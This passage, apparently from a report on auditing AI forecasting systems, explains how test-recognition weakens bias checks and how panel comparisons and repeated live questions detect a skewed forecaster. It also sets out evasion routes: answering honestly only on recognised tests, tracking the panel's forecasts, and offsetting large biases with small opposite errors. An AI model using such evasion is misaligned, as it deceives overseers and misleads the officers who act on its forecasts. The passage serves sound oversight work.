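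If a system recognises only some of the tests, the check is less sensitive but can still work with more tests. If a system with a five-point lean recognises half the tests and answers those honestly, the average lean falls to 2.5 points, and the auditor needs about 100 tests instead of 25. If it recognises nine in ten, the auditor needs about 2,500, which is possible if a computer generates them. Adding tests doesn't help if the system recognises all of them.

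A panel comparison largely avoids the problem of the system recognising a test, because the system gives its forecasts in live use before the auditor chooses which ones to compare. The auditor can also repeat live questions in an obvious test and compare the two sets of answers. If the live answers are five points higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 10 points, about 25 repeated questions will be enough to detect the gap. A system could defeat this check by recognising the repeated questions and giving the same answers, but the panel comparison could still detect its bias.

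To avoid detection, a strategic forecaster that knew about the panel would have to predict the officers' forecasts and stay close to them on average. It could still overstate the chances of operations that the officers were also too optimistic about, or offset a large bias in a few important cases with small opposite errors in routine ones. The auditor can make this offsetting harder by having the panel forecast every important case. If the system overstates the chances in ten of these cases by 15 points each and the panel is unbiased, the comparison has a better than 99% chance of detecting the bias before any of the ten operations begins. The residual test has about a 24% chance after all ten are over.
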